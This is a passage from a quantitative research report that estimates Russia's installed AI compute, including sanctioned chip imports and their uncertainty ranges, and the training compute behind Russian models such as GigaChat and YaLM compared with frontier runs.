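The listed machines need no range because their error is tiny compared with the other errors. Even the choice of unit hardly matters. The 8-bit definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses 16-bit speed for chips without an 8-bit mode, so Sber's 1,200 V100s would count as about 76 H100-equivalents instead of 152. The unlisted machines are assumed to add 10 to 70 per cent to the listed total.

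The documented imports are the servers that Shreya sent from India in 2024. The central value starts from 8,270 H100-equivalents, assuming that the servers with unidentified chips contained A100s, and subtracts 3 per cent for chips that left Russia again or never arrived. The low value subtracts about a fifth, and the high value assumes 8,888 H100s that all stayed. Because the records could be badly wrong, the combined interval also includes a 10 per cent chance that the American sanctions office's much lower total was right and Russia received only 600 to 3,000 of these chips. Epoch treats the ambiguity in OpenAI's power figure the same way.

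Unseen imports are the hardest part to estimate. They include every Nvidia chip that arrived by another route or at another time. This already covers machines such as MSU-270 and any of Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs that did not come from Shreya, so adding them separately would count them twice.

At the low value of 2,000, Shreya would have been by far the most important channel. This value includes about 200 H100-equivalents for MSU-270, up to 800 for the "tens" of servers that Kodik reported for 2026, and about 1,000 for everything else since the invasion. The high value of 30,000 is close to what Russian buyers could have afforded. At 500,000 dollars for an eight-chip server, 30,000 H100s would cost about 1.9 billion dollars, or nearly 160 billion roubles, which is slightly more than Sber's entire AI budget for 2025. Russian buyers could have spent that much over almost five years, but probably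 not several times as much.

With limits this far apart, a lognormal distribution is a sensible choice, since it treats an estimate three times too high and one three times too low as equally likely. Its median is the square root of the product of the two limits:

√(2,000 × 30,000) ≈ 7,700.

This amounts to about one unseen chip for every documented one.

China offers a comparison because researchers estimating its smuggled compute face the same problem with far more evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites indictments and press investigations that point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies about 1.2 undocumented chips for each documented one. The same ratio in Russia would give about 9,900 undocumented H100-equivalents, and the ratio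 at the top of the interval would give almost 36,000.

The ratio could be higher in Russia, since the documented figure covers one exporter over five months, while the Chinese evidence covers many cases over a longer period. It could also be lower, because reporters are most likely to find the largest shipments, and the Shreya servers may have been an unusually big part of a small market. There is no good way to decide how far each objection should move the estimate.

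Chinese accelerators probably add little so far. Epoch assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to customers in China because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. VTB's installation shows that some Chinese chips have reached Russia, but not how many. The central value of 500 H100-equivalents would be roughly 1,600 chips as fast as an A100.

The losses include Yandex's three supercomputers, which were still out of service, and a tenth of the other listed machines. The low case assumes that 25 per cent of newer or unlisted hardware is broken, in storage or waiting for installation; the central case assumes 10 per cent and the high case 5 per cent. If Yandex restarts its machines, the central estimate of the working stock will rise from 15,300 to about 16,400, or to about 15,900 if smoke destroyed half of their chips.

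### Combining the inputs

The low values add up to 10,400 and the high values to 44,200. That range is wider than a 90 per cent interval should be, because every part would have to be unusually small or unusually large at once to reach either end. A numerical approximation of Epoch's sampling method, with independent inputs and the 10 per cent chance of a much smaller Shreya delivery, gives a median of about 18,000 and an interval of 11,000 to 40,000. The same method puts the working stock between roughly 8,500 and 35,000.

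The inputs aren't independent. A buyer who can get Nvidia chips has less reason to order Chinese ones, so the Nvidia and Chinese parts of the stock are unlikely to both be high. Correcting for this would narrow the interval only slightly, because the Chinese part is small.

A second estimate of the total uses company evidence. Suppose that Sber obtained 9,000 accelerators by early 2025 and another 4,500 later that year, as its spending loosely suggests. Suppose also that by the end of 2025 all other buyers together had obtained a third as many as Sber, and that the whole country received 300 eight-chip servers in 2026. Imports would then come to about 20,400 chips. Adding the older machines and the Chinese accelerators would bring the total to about 23,000 H100-equivalents if the imported Nvidia chips were all H100s, or 20,000 if half of Sber's 9,000 were A100s.

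Both results are a little above the central estimate and well inside the interval. They depend heavily on one anonymous expert's count, but they suggest that 18,000 is more likely to be too low than too high. However, the sharp fall in parallel imports since 2024 is a reason not to raise the estimate.

### The industry count of 10,000

The March 2025 count of about 10,000 graphics processors in Russian data centres is too low to fit this estimate, because the listed machines and the Shreya servers alone would contain almost 15,000 accelerators. Either the count left out many data centres, or much of the imported hardware was missing, empty or no longer in Russia.

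Incomplete coverage is the better explanation. For 10,000 to be the national total, at least 4,800 of Shreya's 8,888 chips would have to be absent, Russia would have to have bought almost nothing else in the three years after the invasion, and the report of 9,000 new chips at Sber would have to be badly wrong. Incomplete coverage requires only that whoever made the count did not know what owners such as Yandex and Sber had in their own data centres.

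Slow installation might explain part of the gap, since a count of running processors would omit servers not yet installed. However, the last recorded Shreya shipments left India in August 2024, seven months before the article appeared. Epoch assumes that OpenAI starts using chips 1.5 to six months after they are sold. Russian firms may take longer, but most of the servers should have been running by March 2025.

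If 3,000 of the unseen chips had also arrived by then, Russia would have had almost 19,000 accelerators in the central case, and the industry count would have covered about half of them. The industry count is best treated as partial, so the estimate does not use it as an upper limit.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table moves one input at a time from its low value to its high value and leaves the others at their central values.

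| Input changed | Installed stock (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Unseen imports | 12,500 to 40,500 |
| Chinese accelerators | 17,800 to 20,200 |
| Documented imports | 16,700 to 19,100 |
| Unlisted machines from before the sanctions | 18,000 to 19,000 |

Unseen imports change the result more than ten times as much as any other input in the table. Large errors in the Shreya records would have the next largest effect. If Russia received only about 1,300 of the chips in those records, the central total would drop to 11,500.

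More data can reduce some of these errors. For example, the total changes by about 600 H100-equivalents depending on the type of accelerator in Shreya's 113 unidentified servers, and a few invoices could identify it. Mistakes in individual prices or descriptions also tend to cancel out as an analyst collects more records.

Hidden shipments are missing from every batch of customs records. The central estimate assumes that about half of the Nvidia hardware imported since the invasion has been documented. The low estimate of unseen imports assumes that 80 per cent has been documented, and the high estimate assumes 21 per cent. Another year of the same customs data would make the documented total more accurate, but it would not show which of these percentages is right.

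Russian customs records for ordinary processors show how large this error can be. According to TechSpot, they list imports of 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 in 2023. Yet one Russian computer maker, Rikor, said it bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, about 30 per cent more than in 2023, though some could have come from stocks already in Russia.

Some of the concealment is organised. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026) reports that Russian military intelligence actively helps supply the arms industry with sanctioned goods. AI servers bought this way would be among the least likely to appear under their real names. Research on China has the same bias towards undercounting. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and counted only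 chips explicitly mentioned in them. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the volume of diverted chips.

One remedy is to compare two countries' records of the same trade, which can reveal signs of smuggling that neither record would show alone. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

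This test barely works for Russia any more because Russia's side of the comparison has large gaps. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2026) instead relies on what Russia's trading partners say they exported, so its figures omit any shipment that the exporting country does not record as bound for Russia. Evidence that does not come from traders, such as satellite images of data centres, their electricity use and the models that Russian firms train, would narrow the range more.

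Estimates of hidden imports are wide even for China, where the evidence is much better. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If that figure includes the servers around the chips, it is enough for about a million H100s, 50% more than Epoch's median for the period up to the end of 2025. The fifteenfold range for Russia's hidden imports is no wider than CNAS's range for China.

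### Published totals and rankings

The closest thing to an official total is the starting capacity of 0.073 exaflops in Russia's national AI strategy, as reported in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Read as dense 16-bit speed, that would equal only 74 H100s, which is impossibly low for a country that had listed more than 4,700 A100s. But it almost exactly matches the combined Linpack score of the seven Russian machines in the November 2021 TOP500, about 74 petaflops. The figure therefore looks like a 64-bit total for publicly listed supercomputers, and it is almost no help in estimating what Russia has bought since. CSIS gives no chip count of its own, but concludes that Russia is not competing in frontier AI and mostly adapts open-weight models from Western and Chinese developers.

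The State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, with data up to 1 October 2026, lists no Russian cluster, although Russia has at least four large enough to be included. The index draws on the TOP500, and its list of A100 machines goes down to an Australian system with 16 of the chips. Chervonenkis, with 1,592, would come sixth on that list. Yandex's other two machines and Christofari Neo would take the next three places, ahead of Sweden's Berzelius with 752.

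*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset and analysis of individual machines by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, has a similar limitation. It can only include machines that leave public evidence. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data on AI clusters, warned that the Chinese figures covered only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds. The warning applies at least as strongly to Russia, where owners stopped submitting new AI machines to the world ranking in 2021.

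*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) includes a profile of Russia, but it compares countries by the positions they hold in the AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished models. A country can hold many of those positions and own few accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates national shares of compute from customs records. It estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving 18 per cent for all other countries combined. A ranking within that remainder would be especially unreliable for Russia, because its chips often pass through other places that the records list as the buyer.

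For a rough comparison, the State of AI Report lists a data centre in Armenia, Firebird DC-1, that began operating in August 2026 with 6,144 Nvidia B200s. At about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, these provide roughly 14,000 H100-equivalents, more than three quarters of the central estimate for all of Russia.

### Russia's share of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. The 20 million figure is the right one to compare with Russia's installed stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, it includes all delivered chips, whether or not they are online, and does not subtract retired ones.

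The central estimate of Russia's stock, 18,200 H100-equivalents, is 0.09 per cent of that total, and even 40,000 would be 0.2 per cent. These shares are too high, because they compare Russia's stock in December 2026 with the world's a year earlier. Epoch finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world stock grew at the same rate in 2026, it is now around 50 million H100-equivalents, and Russia has slightly less than 0.04 per cent of it.

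The largest companies each own far more AI compute than Russia does. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and about 275 times the central estimate for Russia. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had about 852,000 at the end of 2025, or 47 times as many as Russia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, an average of almost 22,000 a day, which is more than the central estimate of Russia's total stock.

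## How large a model Russia can train, and has trained

Russia's stock of about 18,000 H100-equivalents cannot all be used to train one model, because the chips belong to different owners and are in different buildings. The largest Russian training run with public evidence is probably the one for Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra, released in November 2025, which took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Sber would have needed about 1,000 H100s for 100 days. It could plausibly do a run three times as large with the chips it reportedly owns, but a run ten times as large would need a cluster that nobody has shown to exist.

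### The capacity formula

A cluster's training capacity is the product of four numbers:

training capacity = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time.

If all 1,592 of Chervonenkis's A100s worked for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation, the result would be

1,592 × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is what the machine could do when new, before ageing and the October strikes.

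The same calculation for the 8,888 accelerators in the Shreya shipments, assuming that they are all H100s in one cluster, gives

8,888 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is an upper bound, because the servers may have gone to several buyers. Ten buyers with equal shares could each perform only 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

The 100-day run is a convention. A longer run gives proportionally more FLOP, but chips and training methods improve in the meantime, and a flaw found late wastes more work. Training with 8-bit numbers could in theory double the second result, but the real gain is smaller because some of the arithmetic needs more precision and the network gets no faster. Chervonenkis would gain nothing, because the 8-bit mode of its A100s handles only whole numbers, which is adequate for running many finished models but not for training large ones.

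### Why the chips need one fast network

In a large training run, groups of chips work on different pieces of text at the same time. After each batch, they have to combine their corrections to the model's weights before any can start the next. The bigger the model, the more data they have to exchange.

*GigaChat Family* (2025), a technical paper from Sber's GigaChat team, gives enough detail about one small model to estimate how much splitting training between two sites would slow it down. The model has 20 billion parameters, and each batch contained about 16 million tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A cluster the size of Christofari Neo would take about 3.5 seconds to do the arithmetic for one batch. The resulting corrections to the parameters, at two bytes per parameter, come to 40 gigabytes. Two sites joined by a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take 32 seconds to exchange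 them, so the chips would be idle about 90 per cent of the time. Inside a data centre, many links of 200 gigabits per second or more work in parallel, and the exchange can overlap with the next piece of arithmetic.

Even so, *GigaChat Family* describes communication bottlenecks in Sber's runs with more than 256 GPUs. The team gave each chip more text per step instead of adding chips with the same workload, so each chip had more arithmetic to do while data was travelling. Other training methods let distant sites exchange corrections less often, though less efficiently. Training across separate sites is therefore possible, but adding up Yandex's three machines in two cities would overstate what they could train together.

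### Serving users takes chips from training

A chip running a model for customers cannot train another at the same time. Sber's model card for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, the March 2026 version of its flagship, includes example settings for running one copy on 16 chips in two servers. Each copy can serve many users at once, but a popular product needs many copies. A hundred copies would take 1,600 chips, which is probably more than Sber used to train the model.

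Its successor, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, is cheaper to run. The example settings on its GigaChat card need eight chips, and the card lists a gain of about 20 per cent in text generation speed. Sber offers the model free in its GigaChat assistant (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*), so higher demand could easily use up the savings.

Owners can move chips between serving users and training models, for example by training at night or postponing a new model. But a bank or search company with millions of users can rarely give a whole cluster to training for 100 days.

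### Estimating training compute from a finished model

The formula needs a chip count, which Russian developers seldom publish. They are more willing to publish a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, and these give a second route to the answer:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more, because the chip has to calculate corrections for both the parameters and the intermediate results. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which is small for short texts and grows with their length.

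The rule counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of weights and send each token through only a few of them. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion parameters but uses 36 billion for each token, so applying the rule to all 702 billion would make the estimate almost 20 times too high.

Sber's measurements support using the active parameters. The model in *GigaChat Family* activates about 3.3 billion of its 20 billion parameters. Under the rule, it should need 2.4 times less arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, and Sber found that it trained about twice as fast. The time spent sorting tokens among the blocks may explain the small difference.

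### YaLM 100B as a check

Yandex's YaLM 100B, from 2022, is a useful test because the company published both the hardware and the amount of text. According to Yandex's *YaLM 100B*, the documentation that came with the model, training took about 65 days on 800 A100s and covered 300 billion tokens. The model has 100 billion parameters, all of them active, so the rule gives

6 × 100 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

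The token count looks reasonable. Yandex also says the training text was 1.7 terabytes, which comes to between five and six bytes per token. That would be a normal token length for a mixture of Russian and English, since Russian letters take two bytes each and English letters take one.

At their rated speed, 800 A100s could do 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 65 days. The run used only about 13 per cent of that, about a third of the 40 per cent assumed in the capacity formula. The 65 days may include pauses and restarts, and Yandex was using immature software to train a model that was very large for its time. An analyst who had only the finished model and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would have inferred that Yandex used about 260 A100s instead of 800.

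The rule is thus better for estimating how much computation went into training a model than what hardware performed it. If Yandex used Chervonenkis no more efficiently, 100 days would yield about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10^24. It would probably do better now, since the field has had years to improve its training software.

### Sber's smaller models

*GigaChat Family* says the 3.3-billion model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in total, which gives 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper's other figures don't quite match this total. It gives 9.5 trillion tokens for the main stage and 1.8 trillion for training the model to handle longer texts, but its breakdown by type of data adds up to 8.3 trillion. The estimate could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a small range compared with the uncertainty about chips.

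The paper also puts the carbon dioxide emissions from training at 251,000 kilograms, which gives an indirect clue about the hardware. Assuming that each kilowatt-hour emitted 0.4 kilograms and that cooling added 30 per cent to the servers' electricity use, the servers used about 480,000 kilowatt-hours. At the rated power of Nvidia's A100 servers, this would be roughly 590,000 chip-hours, or a month on all of Christofari Neo, and utilisation would have been about 30 per cent. With H100s, it would have been nearer 15 per cent. The calculation is too rough to identify the chip, but it suggests that Sber was using its hardware at least as well as Yandex had in 2022.

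In November 2025 Sber released GigaChat 3 Lightning, a small model with 1.8 billion active parameters. A copy of its model card, Ollama's *GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B*, lists 20 trillion training tokens. That implies 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, slightly more than for YaLM 100B, although GigaChat 3 Lightning uses less than a fiftieth as many parameters per token.

### GigaChat 3 Ultra

Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra at the same time as Lightning. The number of active parameters is public, but the number of tokens is less certain. The cards for Sber's Ultra models give no total. A software directory entry, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, gives a corpus of 14 trillion tokens, and with that number the rule gives

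6 × 36 × 10^9 × 14 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The company immers.cloud, which rents out servers to run the model, says in *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview* that the dataset has over 20 trillion tokens. That would raise the estimate to 4.3 × 10^24. The company may have taken this figure from Lightning's model card, since the two models came out together and both descriptions use similar wording about languages.

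Both numbers could also be right. The size of a corpus is the amount of distinct text in it, and developers often train a model on the best parts more than once. *GigaChat Family* reports 8.3 trillion tokens of training from 5.3 trillion distinct tokens. If Sber repeated its data to the same extent for Ultra, a corpus of 14 trillion tokens would provide 22 trillion tokens of training, and the estimate would be 4.8 × 10^24.

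Fourteen trillion tokens is an ordinary amount for a model of this design. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 417*, gives a figure of around 15 trillion for the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The estimates below use 14 trillion, but the true compute is more likely to be higher than these estimates than lower.

### The cluster that Sber needed

DeepSeek-V3 is a good comparison because Sber modelled GigaChat 3 Ultra on it. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, published on Sber's GitHub account, salute-developers, describes the model as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported that its main training stage covered 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 is Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same 16-bit speed but slower links between chips.

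The rule puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the chip-hours used gives about 340 teraflops per chip, or 35 per cent of the H100's dense 16-bit speed. At the same efficiency, training GigaChat 3 Ultra would have taken 2.45 million chip-hours, or 1,020 H100s running for 100 days.

Sber has not published how long its run took or how efficient it was. The table shows how much these two unknowns affect the estimated number of chips.

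| Length of run | H100s at 40% utilisation | H100s at DeepSeek's 35% | H100s at YaLM's 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1,500 | 1,700 | 4,600 |
| 100 days | 900 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 200 days | 440 | 510 | 1,400 |

With 20 trillion tokens, every number would be 43 per cent higher. DeepSeek's efficiency would be hard to match, since the company is well known for careful engineering. But Sber could copy DeepSeek's published methods, and 13 per cent efficiency would be poor for a team that had already trained several large models. Between 700 and 2,000 H100s seems likely.

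Sber is unlikely to have trained GigaChat 3 Ultra on its older hardware. Christofari Neo has 792 A100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation would have needed 354 days of uninterrupted, exclusive use. Sber's previous flagship, GigaChat 2 Max, was in use by March 2025, only eight months before GigaChat 3 Ultra came out. The new model's run could have begun earlier, but Sber was also developing other models and would have struggled to give its best listed machine to one run for a full year. The model is therefore good evidence that Sber had obtained a substantial number of newer chips by 2025, either through grey imports or by renting them abroad.

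The run that trained Russia's largest known model is much weaker evidence of how many accelerators the country has. One thousand H100s would be a ninth of the 9,000 accelerators that Sber had reportedly obtained by early 2025, so the run is consistent with that report, but it would also be consistent with a total of 1,500. If it matched DeepSeek's efficiency, the run took about 102,000 H100-days, less than 2 per cent of the 6.6 million that a national stock of 18,200 H100-equivalents could provide in a year.

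Sber may well have a larger cluster than the one it used for training. If a third of the 9,000 chips were H100s in one place, they could do 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Russia's training capacity in late 2026 is probably between 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which Sber has already shown it can do, and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper end is less certain because it depends on an anonymous count and an assumption about how Sber arranged its chips.

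### GigaChat 3.5 Ultra

The next flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, from July 2026, is smaller. It has 432 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active, so each trillion tokens of training takes 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Its model card does not give the number of training tokens, but Sber told Mitchell's publication that it had used an expanded dataset with more emphasis on text written by people. If "expanded" means at least as many tokens as before, the run took at least 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have taken 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP with 20 trillion tokens and 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP with 30 trillion.

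Sber has released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in the training run. Outsiders may be able to use these to work out the token count if Sber labelled them with the training step and the batch size is known.

The chips are easier to identify for this model than for its predecessor. According to its model card, every stage of training used 8-bit floating-point numbers, and according to GigaChat's announcement, the team wrote its own low-level code in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A100s have no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so there was little point in using them. Sber almost certainly trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on H100s or newer Nvidia chips, and so had not moved its main training work to Chinese accelerators by mid-2026, despite Gref's interest in them.

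A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at DeepSeek's efficiency could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in about 80 days, well within the eight months between the two flagships. Sber may have chosen the smaller model because it could not get more chips, but it also had commercial reasons. A model that fits on one server is cheaper to offer to millions of users and easier to sell to companies that want to run it themselves.

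Sber has since replaced that model. *Sber Unveils Its Flagship Model GigaChat 4* (Sergeeva, 2026) reported in late November on a new flagship that can carry out complex tasks by itself and a 37-billion-parameter model for customers with limited hardware. Adding both to the comparison under the rule requires their active parameter counts and the number of tokens each was trained on.

### Yandex's models

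Yandex's later models are weaker evidence about its hardware. *YandexGPT (language model)*, a June 2025 reference page on systems-analysis.ru, lists YandexGPT 5 Lite as having 8 billion parameters and being trained on about 15 trillion tokens. These figures imply 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, four times as much as YaLM 100B. Fine-tuning on 320 billion tokens would add only 2 per cent.

Chervonenkis could have trained this model in 42 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or in about four months at YaLM's 13 per cent. Yandex would therefore have needed no chips beyond those it bought in 2021, though it may have had others. Its larger model of the same generation, YandexGPT 5 Pro, would be a better test of whether it needed more, but systems-analysis.ru has no parameter count for it. *GigaChat Family*, a competitor's paper, fairly criticises the YandexGPT models because they "lack transparency"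 about their architecture and training.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B (Yandex, 2022) | 100 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| GigaChat-A3B (Sber, described in 2025) | 3.3 billion | about 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite (Yandex, 2025) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning (Sber, 2025) | 1.8 billion | 20 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 |
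| GigaChat 3 Ultra (Sber, 2025) | 36 billion | 14 trillion, unconfirmed | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Sber, 2026) | 28 billion | 14 to 20 trillion, assumed | 2.4 to 3.4 × 10^24 |

GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has no row because it appears to share most of its training with GigaChat 3 Ultra. Its model card describes changes to the later training stages and refers to the "base GigaChat 3 training corpus". Listing it as a separate run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would probably count the same training twice.

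### Compute that the rule leaves out

The rule covers one successful pass through the training text. Developers also use compute before and after that pass, and for recent models this extra compute may be large.

For example, the rule counts the compute used to train on synthetic data but not the compute used to generate it. According to Sber's GitHub page, the GigaChat 3 corpus contains about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, including questions and answers about existing texts and millions of mathematics and programming problems. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a model as large as GigaChat 3 Ultra had generated all of them, it would have taken 4 × 10^23 FLOP, equal to 13 per cent of the compute used in the training run.

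The chip time needed would be higher, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At 10 per cent utilisation, the same work would take about 46,000 H100-days, almost half as many as the training run. Reading source texts and generating answers that Sber discarded after quality checks would have added to this. But a smaller model would have needed less chip time for all of this work, and Sber's cards do not identify the models it used.

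Generating synthetic data also requires much less from hardware than training does. Each copy of a model can generate text independently, so the work can be spread across scattered servers, older chips or even a foreign provider. The training data for the model in *GigaChat Family* included only 9 billion distinct synthetic tokens, while GigaChat 3's included about 600 times as many. Sber's use of computing to generate data has evidently grown very quickly, and some of the chips that could never be used in a large training run may be contributing to its models this way.

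Experiments also use compute that is not counted in the final run. The GigaChat team ran more than 1,500 of them to refine its method for 3.5 Ultra, according to its announcement. Most were presumably small. If the average experiment trained a model with 1 billion active parameters on 170 billion tokens, it took 10^21 FLOP, and all 1,500 took 1.5 × 10^24, about half as much as the final run. If the average was a tenth of that, they added only about 5 per cent to the final run. Their total compute therefore can't be estimated well from their number alone, and Sber has given no figure for runs that failed partway through.

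A developer can waste compute even in a successful run. Sber used 1.8 trillion tokens and tens of thousands of steps to adapt the older model to long texts, then found that a few thousand steps would have been enough.

Training after the main stage used to take little compute. Judging by the emissions figures in *GigaChat Family*, turning the base model into a chat assistant added less than 1 per cent to the training compute. But that assistant learned mainly from a fixed set of about 250,000 examples. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra also went through online reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly writes answers, receives scores and adjusts its weights. This combines slow text generation with training, so it can take considerable chip time. Sber credits it with much of the improvement in following instructions but does not say how much compute it used.

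The table gives reasonable estimates for the main training runs, but because of all these omissions, the total compute Sber used on each flagship must have been higher, perhaps by half and conceivably more than double. This would not raise the estimate of the largest single run, because most of the extra work is separate jobs that need far fewer linked chips.

### Models built on foreign weights

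Many Russian models start from weights that foreign developers trained and released. *GigaChat Family* names several examples, including RuadaptQwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Zero-Mistral-Small-24B, which builds on a French model. Their makers train them further on Russian text and instructions, and sometimes replace the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, with one better suited to Russian.

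Applying the rule to such a model as though it were entirely Russian would greatly overstate the compute used in Russia. A model with 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the number Clark gives for Meta's Llama 3, takes 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about the same as GigaChat 3 Ultra. But if the Russian team trained it on only 100 billion more tokens, its own share was 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, 150 times less. Eight servers with a total of 64 H100s could do this in nine days at 40 per cent utilisation. A good adapted model is therefore evidence of skilled engineers and perhaps of a few servers, since most of the training took place in the foreign company's data centre.

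Sber says it trained its flagships from scratch, and for GigaChat 3 Ultra there is evidence beyond the company's word. The model has 702 billion parameters and, according to immers.cloud, 64 layers, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and 61 layers. Sber therefore could not simply have loaded DeepSeek's weights into its own model, though techniques exist for expanding a smaller model into a larger one.

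The evidence for training from scratch is stronger for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. It combines two ways of handling long texts that, according to the GigaChat team, no other open model with hundreds of billions of parameters had combined before. If that is right, there was no foreign model with the same structure to start from. Sber has also published the base model and intermediate checkpoints, which let outsiders look for traces of another model's weights. If Sber had copied weights, it would have had reason to withhold these files.

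## How far Russian training runs fall behind the frontier

Russian developers are much further behind in training compute than in what their models can do. The largest known Russian run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 170 times less than the largest known run of 2025. American developers were already doing runs the size of the Russian one in about 2022. But Sber's July 2026 flagship roughly matched a Chinese model from December 2025 in Sber's own tests, and the best American models had reached that level some 14 to 22 months before Sber.

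### The ratio of training compute

The simplest measure of the gap is the compute of the largest frontier run divided by that of the largest Russian run. The frontier figure is an estimate, because the leading companies no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GigaChat 3 Ultra |
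|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 150 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 50 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 170 |

Epoch AI made all of these estimates, but they are not equally reliable. The Llama estimate is based on published details of the model and its data, while the GPT-4.5 estimate is based on benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The GPT-4.5 estimate may be much too low, since Epoch's staff later wrote that they expected the model to have cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around 500 million dollars.

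For late 2026 the frontier has to be extrapolated. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Early December 2026 is 1.4 years after Grok 4, so the trend gives

5 × 10^26 × 5^1.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the growth rate, four to six times a year, gives a range of 3.5 to 6.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so a run of that size is physically possible. But its owner would have to give the whole site to one model, so the trend figure is probably closer to the upper limit than to the size of the largest actual run. That run is 170 times the size of the Russian one if nobody has exceeded Grok 4, and 1,600 times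 if the trend has held. A middle guess is around 500 times.

Comparing Russia with the largest training run can also exaggerate how far it is from the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is at most about 21 times GigaChat 3 Ultra's.

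The gap has widened. Yandex's YaLM 100B took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train in mid-2022, so the Russian record rose 17-fold in the 3.4 years to November 2025, or about 2.3 times a year. Over the same period, fivefold annual growth would have multiplied frontier compute by about 240.

### The delay in compute

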